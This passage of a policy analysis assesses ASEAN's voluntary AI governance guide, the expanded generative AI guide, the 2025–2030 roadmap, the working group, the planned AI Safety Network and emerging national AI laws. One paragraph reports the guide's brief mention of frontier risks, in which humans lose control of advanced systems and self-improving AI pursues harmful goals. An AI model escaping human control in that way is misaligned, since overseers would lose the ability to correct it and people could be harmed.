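Other commentators wanted ASEAN to go further. Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide*, a commentary on an ISEAS website, welcomed the text but also called for "targeted, binding measures". The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*, from an Australian think tank, suggests that voluntary principles may be a stopgap that gives members time to build capacity. The risk is that members will meanwhile adopt incompatible rules under the influence of outside powers. LawTech.Asia argues that governments should not copy the EU, China or the United States, and can base their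 own frameworks on ASEAN's guidance.

The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at the University of Cambridge, praised ASEAN's "strategic patience", arguing that ASEAN avoided the pitfalls of early regulation by waiting for tested frameworks. This is only partly convincing. Singapore's framework had been in use for several years, but the first duties under the EU's Act took effect a year after ASEAN endorsed its guide, so ASEAN could not have learned from how they worked.

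### Costs, skills and legal remedies

Fong's main practical worry is that the guide will widen the gap between large and small companies. Following it may require technical, risk and compliance staff, whom large companies often already employ. She cites a 2017 study by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, which found that large organisations spend more in total on data-protection compliance but the smallest spend more per head. In a 2023 Thomson Reuters survey, a third of financial firms expected their compliance teams to grow in the coming year.

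Weak safeguards can be expensive too. Fong cites a 2023 report by the consultancy PwC on companies' most serious recent data breaches. Worldwide, 16% of respondents put the cost of their breach at $500,000 to $999,000, and another 16% at $1 million to $9 million.

Companies may also struggle to find the staff. In a 2024 survey by ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, 41% of open privacy jobs took more than three months to fill. ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity workers, estimated in 2023 that the world was short of four million of them, including 2.7 million in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures make Fong's concerns plausible, but none of them measures the cost of following ASEAN's guide or the supply of AI governance staff in Southeast Asia.

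The guide partly addresses the objection about cost by letting smaller companies scale down its measures, for instance by not setting up a central ethics board. The EU was more specific in its 2026 amendments, in which it promised smaller companies a simplified form for technical documentation. Fong suggests phasing in safeguards by risk and offering small companies temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training.

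She also found that companies are not always prepared for AI, even where the government is. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, gave Singapore the region's highest scores for government readiness in 2023. Yet in a survey by the technology company Cisco that year, only 48% of Singaporean organisations counted as fully or moderately prepared for AI, against 71% in Indonesia. Cisco asked managers to rate their own organisations, so Indonesian managers may simply have been more confident. It also surveyed only organisations with at least 500 employees, which left out the small companies that most concern Fong.

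Her other criticism is that the guide concentrates on preventing harm and gives victims little help afterwards. She would start by adapting existing laws, for example extending copyright law to cover AI-generated content, because this is quicker than drafting new ones. But she acknowledges that this approach would work best where courts and regulators are already strong. On the World Bank's 2021 measure of the rule of law, ASEAN's high-income members had an average percentile rank of 89. Vietnam's was 48.6, Laos's 27.4, Cambodia's 19.2 and Myanmar's 5.8.

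In the guide's defence, it leaves existing legal rights intact and advises companies to offer people reviews of decisions that seriously affect them. That advice matters most where courts are weakest, but people there have little recourse if a company ignores it.

### Whose ideas does the guide express?

Elina Noor, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised a different objection while ASEAN was still drafting the guide. *AI rules needed in ASEAN, experts say* (Sarmiento, 2023), a China Daily report, reports her view that the region's governments see AI through a "pragmatic, utilitarian lens" and tend to adapt concepts developed in the Global North to local conditions. Noor wanted them to start from the region's own history, society and culture, and to use technology to redress structural inequities. She still thought ASEAN guidelines could give the region more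 control over its digital future.

The finished guide largely supports her view. Its template is Southeast Asian, but from the region's richest country, and its principles closely resemble the EU's. The guide advises companies to consider local culture when they assess risks, but this falls well short of basing its principles on regional experience. On the other hand, shared concepts make it easier for companies to work across borders, which was one of ASEAN's aims.

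Grace Yuehan Wang, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, sees more independence in ASEAN's choices. In *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, she argues that the guide avoids taking sides among the great powers and combines Chinese innovation with an American business spirit. She thinks strict rules would have discouraged the experiments that help the region's technology companies grow.

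Wang also provides some evidence against her own reading. She notes that ASEAN sent the draft to American companies, while nothing public suggests that any Chinese company received it. In the guide's introduction, ASEAN names frameworks from Singapore, the EU, the OECD and UNESCO, but none from China. The guide is neutral in that it doesn't commit members to any foreign legal model, but its ideas come mostly from Western or Singaporean sources. Wang ends by asking whether ASEAN may eventually have to pick a side to reach agreement within the region.

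### Gaps in the guide's coverage

*Beyond the Matrix*, a 2025 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, identifies four gaps in ASEAN's approach: a lack of binding enforcement, unequal readiness among members, weak oversight of data centres, and ASEAN's absence as a bloc from global AI bodies. The first two are in tension, since unequal readiness, according to the article, may make a uniform approach "impractical, if not impossible". On the government index it uses, Singapore ranked 2nd in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Binding rules with deadlines that vary by member might address both problems, though every government would have to agree to them.

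The concern about data centres is partly about American policy. CSIS cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained AI models there on American chips that the United States does not allow companies to export to China. This is a gap in the region's oversight, but export controls have little to do with companies' ethical use of AI, so ASEAN would do better to address them in a separate agreement.

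Although ASEAN is absent from global bodies, its members Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. They signed as individual countries, which gives smaller members such as Laos no voice.

### Rights groups

Human-rights and digital-rights organisations appear to have published little about the guide itself. The closest thing to a collective response came two years later, in a paper on ASEAN's digital policies in general. *Civil society pushes for rights-based digital future in ASEAN* (Nacional, 2026) reports that Access Now, EngageMedia, FORUM-ASIA, Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation produced the paper after reviewing more than 16 documents. They concluded that ASEAN emphasises economic efficiency too much and does too little to promote human rights. Oxfam also points to weak monitoring of results and civil society's limited part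 in decisions.

The Daily Tribune (2026) reported that the groups want ASEAN's human-rights commission to develop a regional framework for AI in consultation with civil society. They also ask for guidelines that protect people's right to opt out of AI-powered services. Under the 2024 guide, companies need only consider offering this choice. The EU's AI Act does not contain a general right to opt out either.

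## What the guide recommended to governments, and what has been done since

### The five national recommendations

Most of the guide is for companies, but two short sections address policymakers. The first makes five recommendations to national governments, on skills, industry, research, tools and public awareness.

ASEAN distinguishes between workers who operate AI applications, those who maintain them and those who build them, and suggests that governments train people for the level their jobs require. Universities could send lecturers on secondment to AI companies to keep courses up to date. ASEAN also recommends that governments help people whose jobs change or disappear, such as field agronomists, whom farmers may need less once software can advise them on their crops.

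The guide suggests that governments support AI companies by releasing selected public data free of charge and offering short-term grants to businesses adopting AI. Governments could also set up an online marketplace where start-ups tell investors about their products and how they follow AI governance principles. This would reward companies for good governance, but the guide does not suggest that anyone check the start-ups' claims.

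For research, ASEAN proposes grants, scholarships and sandboxes, where researchers can try out a product under the authorities' supervision before launching it.

The recommendation on tools is most closely tied to the rest of the guide. ASEAN's examples include AI Verify, testing software from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It runs technical tests of a system's explainability, fairness and robustness, and checks a company's processes for other principles, such as accountability and human-centricity. Governments could subsidise training for employees who want to use such tools.

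Finally, the guide recommended that governments inform citizens about AI through roadshows, social media and lessons in verifying sources. Governments could also introduce people to AI through chatbots on public websites, as long as they tell users that a machine is answering and let them report faults.

None of the five recommendations is to pass a law. They mostly concern workforce development and a supportive environment for business, as the US-ASEAN Business Council observed. ASEAN comes closest to regulation when it suggests that governments make their data-protection laws consistent with their work on AI governance, including on when developers may train systems on personal data.

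The emphasis on capacity is reasonable, since a law achieves little without people who can enforce it. However, ASEAN proposes training for workers, students and company staff, but not for regulators.

### A roadmap for governments

ASEAN partly filled this gap with the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap*, a plan for 2025 to 2030. Two consultancies, Access Partnership and DAI, worked on it with funding from the American aid agency USAID. In the roadmap, ASEAN (2025) puts training for public officials first among eight regional priorities. It also provides a self-assessment of 40 questions and gives governments different tasks according to how developed their AI sectors are:

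| Level | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Write a national AI strategy; name a body to coordinate it; strengthen privacy enforcement |
| Promising | Empower the national AI body; set up a regulatory sandbox |
| Advanced | Review existing AI frameworks; develop provisions or regulations for at-risk groups |

The roadmap therefore goes a little further towards regulation than the guide. But the first question in its self-assessment is whether a country has a "policy/strategy/law/regulation/framework", so a country with a strategy and no law can answer yes. The roadmap divides many tasks into short-, medium- and long-term steps but leaves the length of each period to individual governments, so it imposes no deadlines.

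The consultancies had planned to help carry out the roadmap until 2029 under a partnership between ASEAN and USAID. They were to score each member in 2025, draw up an implementation plan in 2026 and draft country reports in 2027. The United States closed USAID in July 2025, so this work has probably lost its main source of funding.

How the roadmap was approved is also slightly unclear. *ASEAN's AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries* (Superamanian, 2026), a presentation by the head of the ASEAN Secretariat's digital economy division, says that the digital ministers endorsed it in January 2025, but their joint statement from that month does not mention it. The slides describe the roadmap's purpose but report no results.

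ASEAN's more recent plans still emphasize promotion. In 2026 its officials were preparing a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI, which would cover training, awareness and the adoption of standards. The declaration could help smaller companies with the costs of following the guide if the standards come with money or staff.

### The working group on AI governance

The guide also recommends that ASEAN, as a region, set up a working group, adapt the guide to generative AI, and compile a compendium of use cases.

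ASEAN acted fastest on the guide's proposal for a working group with representatives from every member state. The group could develop regional governance tools, advise on skills and investment, bring researchers together and recommend updates as the technology changed. ASEAN set it up in March 2024, a month after the ministers' meeting, at a retreat for senior digital officials and telecommunications regulators in Phnom Penh. Singapore's IMDA chairs the group and, according to its web page *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, last updated in September 2025, also led the development of the 2024 guide.

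The group's remit soon grew. In a joint statement after their meeting in Bangkok (ASEAN, 2025), the ministers gave the group and the senior officials above it the central role in coordinating AI governance, and invited ASEAN's other bodies to work with them on AI. The group may now write frameworks and standards, develop assessments for particular industries, do joint research and organise training. It cannot bind governments or investigate companies.

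The group has published little. IMDA's page lists two documents under the group's projects, the expanded guide on generative AI and the 2024 guide, which ASEAN finished before the group existed. The group had met five times by September 2025. It held its June 2025 meeting alongside a Microsoft seminar, and its September meeting alongside a course for policymakers held with Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

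Companies thus have regular contact with the group, while independent civil society seems to have much less. IMDA's two examples under "Academia and Civil Society" are the ASEAN Foundation, which is ASEAN's own foundation, and UNESCO, a United Nations agency. Neither is an independent campaigner for people whom AI might harm.

At their next meeting, in Hanoi in January 2026, the ministers noted the group's progress in dialogue with industry and in training. The joint statement from ASEAN (2026) also mentions a separate public-private project on AI, whose recommendations are "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". The ministers also adopted a declaration which, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*, calls for the group to lead the harmonisation of AI policies. Harmonisation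 is more ambitious than the guide's aim of making national frameworks interoperable, and it will be harder to achieve now that members have begun to write their own laws.

### The expanded guide on generative AI

The 2024 guide lists six risks of generative AI:

- **Mistakes and anthropomorphism.** Systems can give convincing but wrong answers, for example to medical questions.
- **Inaccuracy and disinformation.** People can use them to produce fake news on a large scale.
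- **Deepfakes and fraud.** Criminals can impersonate others, or write phishing emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away.
- **Intellectual property.** Developers may train systems on copyrighted works without permission, and the output may resemble those works too closely.
- **Privacy and confidentiality.** Models can memorise personal data and reveal it later, and employees may type company secrets into a chatbot.
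- **Bias.** Models can repeat stereotypes, as when an image generator shows an "African worker" in tattered clothes and a "European worker" as wealthy.

The first heading combines two different problems. Hallucinations are convincing mistakes in a system's output, while anthropomorphism is people's tendency to treat software as if it were human. The 2024 guide and the expanded guide discuss only hallucinations, so they overlook the risk that users will become attached to a chatbot or trust it too much.

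ASEAN suggested in 2024 that adapting the guide to these risks would be a good first project for the working group. The group had a draft ready for discussion that autumn. The Phnom Penh Post article *ASEAN nations collaborate on AI governance, Cambodia leads regional efforts* describes a consultative workshop on 17 October attended by representatives of all ten countries. ASEAN published the result, the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, on 17 January 2025.

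The expanded guide has a different audience from the original. Its policy recommendations are for ASEAN's regional policymakers, and it expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments. They cover nine areas:

| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users should share responsibility |
| Data | Share datasets in regional languages; develop a common approach to personal data |
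| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines; agree what developers should disclose about their models |
| Incident reporting | Develop a common understanding of what an incident is and how to report it |
| Testing and assurance | Develop tests that reflect the region's languages and cultures; agree on preferred tools |
| Security | Share information on attacks; encourage rewards for people who find vulnerabilities |
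| Content provenance | Share experience of watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content |
| Safety and alignment research and development | Bring researchers and national AI safety institutes together |
| AI for public good | Compile a compendium of use cases; educate the public |

The nine headings and their order match those of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation published in May 2024. Singapore therefore supplied the structure of both ASEAN guides, but several of the proposals under these headings are specific to the region. For example, ASEAN wants more training data in Southeast Asian languages because leading Western models often perform poorly in them. It cites PhoGPT, a Vietnamese model trained on 102 billion words, and ThaiLLM, on which the Thai government is spending about $3 million.

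ASEAN presents all the proposals as "areas to explore", and most involve holding forums, sharing information or agreeing on terms. Some could still be useful. If members used the same definition of an AI incident, regulators could compare reports and notice when a product was causing harm in several countries. But ASEAN sets no date for agreeing on a definition and names no body to collect the reports.

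The expanded guide gives companies some advice on applying the seven principles to generative AI. For instance, they can check a language model for bias with BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. ASEAN does not suggest what score would be acceptable, and it keeps the 2024 risk method, including the unclear definition of high risk.

The guide has one page on "frontier and systemic risks". ASEAN mentions that AI could help people make biological or other weapons, that humans might lose control of advanced systems, and that self-improving systems could pursue goals harmful to people. The systemic risks include job losses and energy and water use. ASEAN describes these risks as "not widespread" in the region and cites a broad consensus that existing technology could not escape human control.

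That judgement dates from January 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at working without supervision. People in Southeast Asia also use models built elsewhere, so they can be exposed to a risk even if it is not widespread in the region. The nine policy areas contain no specific measure against loss of control except sharing research.

### The AI Safety Network

ASEAN has since begun to create a body for that research. At their October 2025 summit in Kuala Lumpur, its leaders adopted a declaration on establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, reports that Malaysia led the feasibility study. The network will support the working group, promote safety research and help members build expertise. It follows the expanded guide's suggestion to link national safety institutes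 and gives a country other than Singapore a leading role in ASEAN's work on AI.

Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary. In Shanghai on 18 July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN* that ASEAN would formally establish it "within this year". The network therefore still did not formally exist nine months after the declaration.

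### The missing compendium

ASEAN does not appear to have published the compendium, which was meant to show how organisations in the region had applied the guide, in the hope that others would follow. In the expanded guide, ASEAN again proposed a compendium, this one of generative AI use cases with a focus on the public sector. Neither the ministers' statements of 2025 and 2026 nor the accounts of ASEAN's AI work by Superamanian in March 2026 and Kao in July mention a finished version.

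The available cases are the six in the 2024 guide and four more in the expanded one: PhoGPT, ThaiLLM, an internal programme at the consultancy Accenture, and Project Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit for testing language models. The new cases add Vietnam and Thailand to the countries represented. But PhoGPT and ThaiLLM are mainly examples of how to build a model for a neglected language, so they provide little evidence of whether the guide's advice on governance works.

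The roadmap proposes a better design, a regional repository that would include unsuccessful projects as well as successful ones, and suggests a standard template for submissions. A company could learn more from a system that another company had to withdraw than from a list of good practices. However, the roadmap assigns the repository to countries with "emerging" AI sectors, which probably have the fewest cases to contribute. The consultancies planned to begin the groundwork in 2025 under the USAID partnership.

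A compendium would have been the most direct evidence that companies use the guide. Without one, ASEAN can point to the guide's influence on its own later documents, but to few companies that changed their practices because of the guide.

### National laws and guidelines

While ASEAN was adding to its voluntary guidance, some members moved towards binding rules. Vietnam has gone furthest. Its National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. Thailand has a draft law.

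A June 2026 policy brief by SEACEN (2026), a research and training centre for central banks, gives a rough picture of the other countries. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines, like Thailand, were developing or revising strategies, guidelines and draft laws, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were at an early stage. The brief describes Vietnam as having a strategy and principles, with legal work under way, so its information on the other countries may also be somewhat out of date.

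There is little evidence that the new laws borrow from the guide. Vietnam's law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, as the guide does, but regulating AI according to risk is now common, including in the EU. Legislators would also find little to copy in the guide, since it lacks the precise definitions and penalties that a statute needs.

Brunei is the most likely case of direct influence. In June 2024 Fong found that it had no AI governance policy. By 2026 its technology regulator had published a second edition of a *Guide on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam*. The Star's *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices* (2026) reports that the new edition adds use cases and the risks of generative AI, after a public consultation that began in November 2025. The Brunei guide's title is almost the same as ASEAN's, and the additions resemble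 those that ASEAN made a year earlier. These similarities suggest, but do not prove, that Brunei used the regional text as a model.

The guide's influence is easier to see in diplomatic texts. In a June 2024 statement, ASEAN's science ministers called it a "foundational document" (ASEAN, 2024). The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) cites both the original and the expanded guide. These references show that governments accept the guide as ASEAN's common position.

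Kao calls the guide a "baseline standard" for the region. In September 2026 the legal scholar Han-Wei Liu similarly described a voluntary regional floor beneath differing national laws. These descriptions fit the overall arrangement, since ASEAN offers common principles and each government decides whether to add binding rules. But a legal minimum is normally binding, while the guide is optional even in countries where it may be the only AI-specific standard.

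SEACEN argues that voluntary principles will not be enough without training, practical testing and coordination between regulators. It advises central banks to make AI part of their ordinary supervision of the financial sector, keep inventories of AI systems, classify uses by risk and make sure that a human is accountable. This would give parts of the guide some force without waiting for a new law. For example, a bank that scored loan applicants with AI might have to justify its risk rating to a supervisor.

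Kao said in July 2026 that ASEAN's members had finished negotiating the legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement and would sign it that November. On AI, Superamanian's slides describe mechanisms for cooperation on standards and regulations, so the agreement would help regulators work together but is unlikely to turn the guide's principles into law.

Some members want more than this. Indonesia called for a common regional framework in June 2026. Singapore will be well placed to respond, since it takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027 and its agency has led the working group. But it would need agreement from Vietnam, which already has its own AI law, and from governments that have barely begun to write an AI policy.
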